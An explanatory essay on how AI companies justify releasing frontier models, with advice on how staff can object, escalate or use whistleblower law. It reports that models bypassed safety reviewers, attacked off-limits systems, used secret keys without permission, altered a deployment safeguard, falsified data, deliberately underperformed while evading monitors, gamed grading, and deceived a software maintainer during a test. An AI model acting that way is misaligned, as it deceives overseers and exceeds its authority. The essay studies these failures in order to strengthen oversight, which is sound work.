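The argument about sabotage rests on four claims: experience and training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, the alignment tests found none, the model couldn't undermine those tests, and it had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out long tasks. The last two concern inability, so they get weaker as models become more capable.

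Anthropic's standard for carrying on was that its work should "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it counted was remaining a leading AI company that could do useful things, such as making safety practices workable and informing the world about AI. That benefit is much larger and vaguer than the benefit of deploying one model a few months sooner, so it can justify much more risk. Opus 4.6 was already in wide commercial use when the report came out, so if the argument had failed, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a product, which is harder than delaying one.

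METR reviewed the case in two parts. The first was a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic gave the same rating. METR saw an unredacted copy and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The second was the section on automated research. In May, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion.

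If the burden of proof had been on the developer, that finding would have gone against Anthropic. In practice, METR expected the company to revise the report. The review came more than two months after the report, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The next model came in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary of its system card, the document that accompanies a release, originally described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card.

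Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on August 14 that Anthropic had officially raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new Risk Report covered Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

It is hard to tell how much changed, because "very low" and "low" could each refer to a range of probabilities. If they meant a 0.05 percent and a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the change would cross the 0.1 percent limit that applies at a stakes ratio of 1,000. If they meant 0.001 and 0.01 percent, the risk would still be well below that limit.

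Anthropic went ahead with its next release despite the worse rating. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents. It also described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The level of risk that Anthropic would refuse to accept is therefore higher than "low".

Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it may be specialized for internal work or that releasing it could speed up competitors, so it is not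 a clear example of a model failing an alignment standard.

The August report also revised a February judgment about weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. This problem concerns misuse, but an argument about misalignment can fail in the same way. A reviewer needs evidence both that a safeguard works and that it was running wherever the argument relies on it.

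METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report on October 20 and November 5, 67 and 83 days after the report came out. By then it had done pre-deployment testing on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The reviews therefore came too late to affect the decisions the report covered.

### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating for cyber capabilities. A model with this rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

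OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover severe harm both from attackers misusing the model and from the model taking unauthorized actions by itself. To address unauthorized actions, it called for "a very high standard for alignment" and for safeguards that could quickly detect and contain misaligned actions. It did not quantify either requirement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was still rewriting its framework.

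OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that began before release. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every use that involved tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It paused any work that did not comply. The Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both relied on an internal report that the public can see only in summary.

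#### The alignment evidence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", the company's previous leading model. The table gives some of the results behind this claim.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
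| Attacked off-limits infrastructure during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehavior in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so it could not have trained the model on them. But most of this evidence compares Astra with Sol, and a large improvement over Sol may not be enough. If Astra misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected loss is five times as high.

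The last row comes from 54,218 real coding tasks. OpenAI had each model redo the final step of each task in a simulation, and a monitor flagged misbehavior. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra found a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from being deployed.

Neither model did anything that the monitor judged to be part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such cases in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000, at 95 percent confidence. The simulation covered only one step of each task, so it would probably have missed a plan that took several sessions.

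The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which is less informative for Astra. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter reasoning, often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and can control what it writes much better than Sol. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's misbehavior was less than about 47 percent of its rate for Sol's, Astra was no better than Sol despite having half as many flags. The drop in detection was probably smaller, because the monitor could also see the models' actions, but some of the apparent improvement may be misbehavior the monitor missed.

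#### Less reliable monitoring

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors when told to. In one test, it told the model to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and hide this. A monitor reading the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. This weakens its finding that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. That finding relies on tests that a model could fail on purpose, though there is no evidence that Astra did so.

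Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. They caught every attack on off-limits infrastructure that OpenAI instructed the model to make, and a sensitive version caught nearly all sabotage of the company's code. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes did not give sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team.

OpenAI responded that Astra's alignment results made it "confident in still deploying this model". That reasoning is partly circular, because OpenAI needs good monitoring to know whether the alignment results are right. The company also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. This is the closest it came to saying what would make it refuse a future release, but it did not specify the limit.

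Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's output stated that it was being tested in 41 to 51 percent of runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

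Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain the limits of its alignment evidence more fully, including that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had based the monitoring of Astra's outside users on that system. The vulnerabilities are a reason to trust the monitoring less than OpenAI did in September, though they do not prove that Astra would evade it.

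### Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon

Google tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring. Dragan and Popa reported in October that the model did not do so in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The sabotage tests are evidence about what the model is inclined to do, while Google's 2025 framework mainly concerns what a model is able to do. A model that passes up a chance to sabotage monitoring may still be able to do it. A reviewer would therefore want results from a version of the model that Google had told to evade the monitors, as OpenAI did with Astra.

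The attempts to game grading are much less serious than sabotage, but they happened in real training, where success could have earned the model a reward. A clean result in an artificial test doesn't make them irrelevant. Google titled its account *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but the sabotage tests support only the narrower conclusion that the model did not sabotage monitoring in the situations Google tried. Google deserves credit for disclosing that it accidentally penalized written reasoning, a mistake that gives outsiders a reason to doubt this kind of evidence.

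### The July incident with Mythos 5

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model tried to tamper with a real software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

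The incident happened weeks after Anthropic corrected its rating of the model's alignment risk to "very low". It does not prove the rating wrong, because the rating was about catastrophic harm and ordinary customers use the model with safeguards on. But safeguards only limit what a model can do, and the incident is direct evidence of what Mythos 5 was inclined to do when an assigned task was hard. Alignment tests are supposed to reveal such inclinations.

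Anthropic's February argument focused on whether a model had coherent, dangerous goals across many situations, and the company accepted that the model might be misaligned in particular contexts. It had also noticed misaligned actions on hard tasks in Mythos Preview. So it knew about this kind of behavior but seems to have underestimated how far it could go. When Anthropic raised the risk rating in August, it said that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

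When Anthropic rated Mythos 5's alignment risk "very low" in June, it had not found an incident that was already in its own test transcripts. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar says that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A reviewer might have exposed the gap by asking how many transcripts anyone had read.

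#### Whether the model thought it was a simulation

If a model attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would act in normal use. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic found clear signs in the environment that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

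AISI got a similar result when it replayed its own scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so a test that relied only on those answers would have missed the problem.

Anthropic emphasizes that in its own incidents the models' actions "remained within a narrow scope", since they kept trying to solve the exercises. That is evidence against a hidden plan, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a capable model can do a lot of damage while pursuing the kind of ordinary task people often assign.

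Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they are better aligned or better at recognizing the scenario.

#### Testing Astra on a similar scenario

Before Astra's release, AISI built a simulated test based on recent incidents of this kind. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

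OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would attack off-limits infrastructure had found no attacks. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face incident, and it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions on other tasks during Astra's training. AISI looked for a related tendency in a different setting and found it in about one run in eight. OpenAI published both results, but a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's test would have been far too confident. The drop from 60 runs to 2 also suggests that stating a task's limits explicitly is a simple precaution, though it would not be enough by itself for a Critical model.

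### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Who bore the burden | Was the standard set beforehand? | Did the evidence demanded grow with capability? | What would have led to a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Anthropic, but with the model already on sale | Only in general terms, in a policy that took effect that month | In principle, as models did more work with less oversight | Failing a cost-benefit test that Anthropic itself judged |
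| Anthropic, August | Anthropic, again for models already in use | In general terms | Partly, and incidents led to more investigation | Unclear, since a rise to "low" did not stop the next release |
| OpenAI, Astra | OpenAI, which prepared for a Critical rating once it could not rule one out | The capability threshold was, but the safeguards were not | Yes, with new tests, wider monitoring and safeguards during training | Safeguards that did not "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in the judgment of OpenAI's leadership |
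| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Google, under its own framework | The threshold was, but not the safeguards for its higher level | In principle, once monitoring of reasoning was no longer enough | Unclear, since the framework left the response at the higher level to future research |

OpenAI's standard had the most visible effect. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back a large run until August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. So a standard expressed only in words can delay a model. But an outsider can't use it to show that a company should have refused to release a model, because the company also decides what the words mean.

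These four decisions are too few to show whether the companies' judgments are reliable. Even if all four went well and were independent, the true rate of bad decisions could be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The companies also chose what to publish, and all four decisions ended with a model in use. A company that stops a model for safety reasons may never say so, and one with a weak safety case may publish very little. The sample therefore can't show how often companies stop a model because it fails their standard, or whether companies that publish are more careful than those that don't.

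Asking several companies the same questions at the same time would reduce this bias. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this approach, which assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participation was voluntary, so developers that refuse outside scrutiny would still be missing.

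## How staff can act on the standard

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. They wanted the seals to be at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, but the overnight forecast was well below freezing. NASA managers challenged the data. Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

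Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready. Robert Lund, the vice president who reversed the company's recommendation not to launch, testified that he realized only days later that the burden of proof had shifted.

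The engineers couldn't prove their case because their charts showed only flights with damaged seals, one of which had taken place at 75 degrees. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights below 65 degrees and on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have damage about 1 time in 300. Under the usual burden of proof, which was to show that a launch was safe, the engineers would not have needed this comparison, because nobody could show that the seals worked near freezing.

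The same thing happened in 2003, after insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. According to the accident investigation board, managers wanted them to show that the pictures were mandatory, which was very hard to do without the pictures. The board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. Columbia broke up on its return, and seven more people died.

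Investigators chose these two decisions because they ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the launches that went well after similar objections. But the two cases show that the burden of proof can shift without anyone announcing it. An employee in a deployment review can find out who has to prove what by asking, "If this result is inconclusive, do we go ahead?" If the answer is yes, the objectors have the burden, regardless of the company's policy.

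### Preparing the objection

An employee's first step is to write down, before the results come in, what evidence would be good enough for this model in this job, and what would change their mind in either direction. Dating the note and sharing it with a colleague helps keep the employee from raising the standard later, and makes it harder for others to claim that this happened. An employee who can't name any result that would reassure them is objecting to the deployment itself, and should say so.

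When the evidence falls short, the employee should turn the worry into a specific defeater. "I don't trust the alignment tests" gives the decision-makers nothing to check. Suppose instead that a safety case claims an agent attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, because it made no attempt in 400 tests. The employee could write:

- In 180 of the 400 tests, the agent wrote that it was probably being tested.
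- The other 220 support only a limit of about 1 in 73, so the claim fails without the doubtful tests.
- Running 100 more tests with the internal signal of test recognition suppressed would take two days. If all 100 are clean, I will withdraw the objection.

This objection is easy to answer, and ignoring it would be awkward. Acting on it would also mean a delay of two days, which does little harm if the employee is wrong.

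An objection has to reach the people who decide. The officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that the contractor Thiokol had first advised against it, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. During Columbia's flight, engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to get pictures of the shuttle wrong and close to irresponsible, but he never sent it. An employee should put the objection in the official record of the decision, name the person who ought to answer it, and ask for a written answer before the deployment date. A manager who has to explain in writing why the risk is acceptable may find it hard to do.

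The record should stay on company systems. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats taking documents off those systems as misconduct unless the law protects it, so if an employee copies files home, the dispute may shift from the model to the employee's conduct. A private list of dates and recipients, without confidential content, is safer.

### If the answer is inadequate

The table lists the further steps in the order an employee should normally consider them. The later steps have more serious consequences and are harder to reverse.

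| Step | What it can achieve | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal dissent | Makes the decision-makers respond while they can still change course | Time and some goodwill | They respond and go ahead anyway |
| The board or another independent recipient | Reaches people who can overrule the executives | Often the trust of the employee's managers | The board hears too late, or knows only what executives tell it |
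| Lawful disclosure outside the company | Brings in an authority that may be able to demand documents | Legal fees and perhaps a career | The authority has no expertise or no power to act |
| Refusing the work | Withholds a signature or skill that the company needs | Possibly the job | Somebody else does it |
| Resigning | Draws attention and makes it easier to speak | Income, perhaps equity, and access to new evidence | The news fades, and the company has one doubter fewer |

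Each step needs a deadline, because a reply that takes three weeks comes too late for an employee who raises a concern about a model that launches in two. If the danger is immediate, the employee may be right to go straight to an outside authority.

The Challenger launch shows both the weakness and the value of refusing to sign off. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign the launch recommendation, so a superior in Utah signed it. But McDonald later told the commission about the engineers' objections. Thiokol demoted him, reinstated him under pressure from Congress, and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. His refusal would have had more effect if NASA's rules had required his signature in particular. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs give that kind of veto only to named leaders.

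Before going beyond formal dissent, an employee should see an independent lawyer, because the company's own lawyers work for the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff, gives this advice and cites a finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but not that internal reports are riskier than external ones. If 95 percent of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up most of the retaliation cases even if their individual risk were lower. AIWI also runs a service that gives staff an easy way to check whether a worry is sound, by asking outside experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information.

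### The channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has two internal channels for different kinds of objections. Under its policy, the company should collect internal criticism of each Risk Report, including gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. An employee who thinks the evidence is too weak can use this channel without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The executives see the criticism before they decide, but the board normally sees it only afterward.

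The other channel is for reports that Anthropic has not complied with its policy. Staff can file these anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect staff who file reports from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that lets staff ask informally about a possible violation before filing a report, which helps someone who is unsure whether a rule covers the problem.

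Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" against sabotage, but it doesn't commit the company to making one, so weak evidence of alignment may often violate nothing. An employee has a better chance of showing a violation of one of the company's firm promises, such as disclosing the alignment results for each model a Risk Report covers, or either keeping its safeguards in line with the report or disclosing noteworthy changes.

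At least 200 employees see the Risk Reports without redactions. They can compare the full text with the public version and object if the public version omits something important. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason, that some of the material is highly sensitive, is plausible, but the change also reduced the number of people who could notice an omission. An employee outside the group can't tell whether the redacted text answers their objection.

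OpenAI's policy better suits someone who thinks the evidence is inadequate, because it covers "AI Safety Concerns" that involve no breach of law or policy. Its examples include gaps in alignment work and insufficient safeguards. Staff can raise a concern through normal discussion, with the Compliance team, or anonymously. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

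The review covers whether the right people are deciding on the basis of sufficient information, not whether their decision is correct, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. An employee should therefore base the objection on missing information, such as "the leaders who approved this had not seen the results on test recognition". The policy also states that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, but it makes it easy to close an objection that rests only on a different opinion of the same evidence.

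An intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, which leads to an investigation. The company aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, in ordinary circumstances, to give an update within 30. The policy sets no such targets for safety concerns. So an employee who can truthfully describe a problem as an intentional breach should do so.

AIWI calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company, and judged that it at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board committee, and could not tell whether the promise not to retaliate was legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

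### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled formal dissent among its technical staff for decades, with one procedure for decisions in progress and another for decisions already made. In the first, called non-concurrence, an employee working on a document declines to endorse it and writes down why. The objection and a written response then go to the official who has to sign the document.

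The second procedure is the differing professional opinion, in which an employee submits a written case against an existing decision or policy. A panel that did not work on the decision reviews the case, and the employee can suggest names for one of the seats. A senior manager rules on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. Neither procedure requires the employee to show that anyone broke a rule.

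In July 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the operator had not shown that its equipment would withstand shaking from nearby faults, as its license required. He wanted the plant shut down until the operator had shown this. An AI company's employee might raise a similar objection about the burden of proof. The NRC panel disagreed with Peck, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. He got a reasoned answer, but it took 14 months, and the plant kept running during that time.

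Another NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, began warning in the early 1990s that the agency underestimated the danger from cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2000 a tube failed at the Indian Point plant in New York. The next year a group of the agency's independent safety advisers found merit in several of Hopenfeld's concerns and recommended further work.

Two cases can't show how often the panels are right, and there is no good measure of that. Reviews of the procedures have repeatedly recorded staff fears that using them would hurt their careers. The NRC's experience supports having a written procedure with an independent panel and an appeal, but its process is too slow for AI, where a model may be obsolete in ten months. Non-concurrence is the better procedure to copy, because staff object before the document is signed. An AI developer could give a three-person panel one week to review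 an objection, and hold the deployment until the panel reports.

### What whistleblower law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Deploying an AI system on weak evidence of alignment is usually legal, so an employee needs to know which laws also protect reports of legal conduct. The table shows the law as of late 2026.

| Law | Does it protect a warning when no law is broken? | Whom the employee can tell |
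|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for some employees, if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, certain colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities |
| California's general law | No | Managers, certain colleagues, government agencies |
| New York's general law | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies |
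| EU whistleblower directive | No, but some inadequate risk assessments may break the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| US federal law | Generally not for employees of private companies | Depends on the statute |

SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents can rely on this part of the law. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by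 the legal research institute LawAI, this probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who sincerely believes only that the evidence is inadequate. "Nobody has shown that this model is safe" doesn't identify a specific danger, whereas "This model can edit its successor's training code, and our monitor missed 40 of 200 planted changes" comes much closer. In effect, the law protects employees who can give reasons to think a model is dangerous, and is much less help to those who say that the developer hasn't met its burden of proof. The Challenger engineers likewise had to argue that the launch was dangerous, not just that nobody had shown it was safe.

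SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to suspect a breach can also report it to the authorities. If a company has told the public that its monitoring is reliable, and its own tests suggest otherwise, an employee may have a protected report to make even though no law requires reliable monitoring. This option is less useful the vaguer the framework is, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

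OpenAI staff can check the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and EU rules. The framework covers releases and also some internal deployments, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. Employees should also check whether SB 53 applies to their employer, which depends on how much computing power the company has used in training. In January, LawAI could identify only two covered companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

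Under SB 53, an employee who claims retaliation must show that their protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action, according to the text on FindLaw. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to do so. The civil penalty is weak by comparison, at up to $10,000 per violation, but the employee can also sue for damages.

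Covered employees can use the required anonymous channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but thinly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose anonymity, and have no claim under this law. Large developers must give the reporter monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter.

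Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a seriously inadequate assessment may itself be a breach. This gives an employee in the EU a stronger argument than one in California that weak evidence is reportable. EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only if an earlier report brought no proper action in time, the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. California's SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may tell.

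Congress had not filled the federal gap by the fall. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect private employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if it breaks no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which showed no progress on the bill as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought in August that this gave the proposal its best chance. Congress often passes the defense bill in December, so anyone planning to rely on these protections should check the final text.

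Two older federal laws apply in narrower cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies, which now include Anthropic, if they report suspected fraud on shareholders, and a misleading safety statement might qualify. The Dodd-Frank Act offers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court has held that it protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not those who have told only their company.

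### The danger of acting alone

Even a careful employee can be wrong. Suppose a model is safe enough, and 200 people have read the full Risk Report. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the model is dangerous, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that estimate is likely to be. The same applies to AI companies, since the one most optimistic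 about safety may be the first to release.

This argument is much stronger against irreversible disclosure than against asking for a short delay. Take a model worth $1 billion over ten months, with a 1 percent chance of being misaligned and causing a $30 billion loss. Delaying it by a week costs about $23 million. Suppose the alternative is to publish details of the company's monitoring, which would help attackers and do $1 billion of damage. If any one of the 200 people can trigger either step, the expected cost of false alarms is about $20 million for the delay and about $860 million for the disclosure.

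The expected loss from misalignment is $300 million. A delay that gave reviewers an even chance of catching the problem would save $150 million on average, so it would be worthwhile even though nearly every safe model would set off a false alarm. The disclosure would not be worthwhile even if it always prevented the disaster. During a delay, other people can also examine the objection and end the delay if the objection is mistaken, whereas nobody can unpublish a document. A confidential report to a regulator falls between the two, because the regulator can check it before acting.

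Delays still need limits. With 200 potential objectors, a safe model would attract about two false alarms on average, and a company that paused for another week after each one could wait a long time. The company should examine all objections during one pause and extend that pause only if reviewers find something.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to each other, adjust for the chance that they are the outlier, or defer to a vote or a suitable authority. If staff agreed not to go outside the company unless at least five of the 200 had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a false alarm would fall from 87 percent to about 5 percent. If the model were dangerous and each person had a 5 percent chance of noticing, at least five would notice 97 percent of the time. But if each had only a 2 percent chance, the rule would stop them from going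 outside the company 63 percent of the time.

These figures assume that people judge independently, but colleagues who share an office and a group chat do not. The rule also fails if only one person has seen the crucial log. The employee who saw it should first show it to others who are allowed to see it, and ask for their opinion before giving one. If they look carefully and are not worried, that is evidence that the employee is mistaken. Their silence is much weaker evidence if they haven't looked or are afraid to speak. The Columbia board heard from engineers who had kept quiet because they expected ridicule.

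### Resignations and collective action

A resignation can have a large effect, but the effect is usually hard to separate from that of other events. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the post went viral. Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and before the end of the month OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Both companies were also disclosing break-ins by their models during those weeks, so Coxon's influence on these decisions can't be measured.

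Coxon warned about the whole direction of the two companies. That may be a good reason to leave, but it gave a reviewer no specific claim to check. David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was more useful to a reviewer because he tied the rush between launches to safety reports he had written. An employee who resigns over a specific model should, within the law, identify the requirement the company failed to meet.

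Leaving can also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. Anyone thinking of resigning should have a lawyer read the equity and severance terms first.

Staff who act together share the personal risk, and their warning is harder to dismiss as one person's mistake. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter to ask for the right to warn the public. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

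A company can't easily retaliate against all 1,100 people who signed the letter. But their signatures are not all independent judgments, since people sign partly because their colleagues have. The letter also concerned policy for the whole industry, and people who agree on that can still disagree about every particular model. Five specialists who had each examined the safety case and found the same defeater would be better evidence for a deployment decision.

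*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that in November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profit first.

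The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many had seen the evidence themselves, and worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of the two companies' staff. Still, that many consistent accounts from insiders are hard to explain as a single false alarm, and neither company denied them in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The news that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models came six days later.

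Anthropic's answer is right about internal use. Some staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can ask what evidence justifies the access it already has, who approved that access, and what result would end it.
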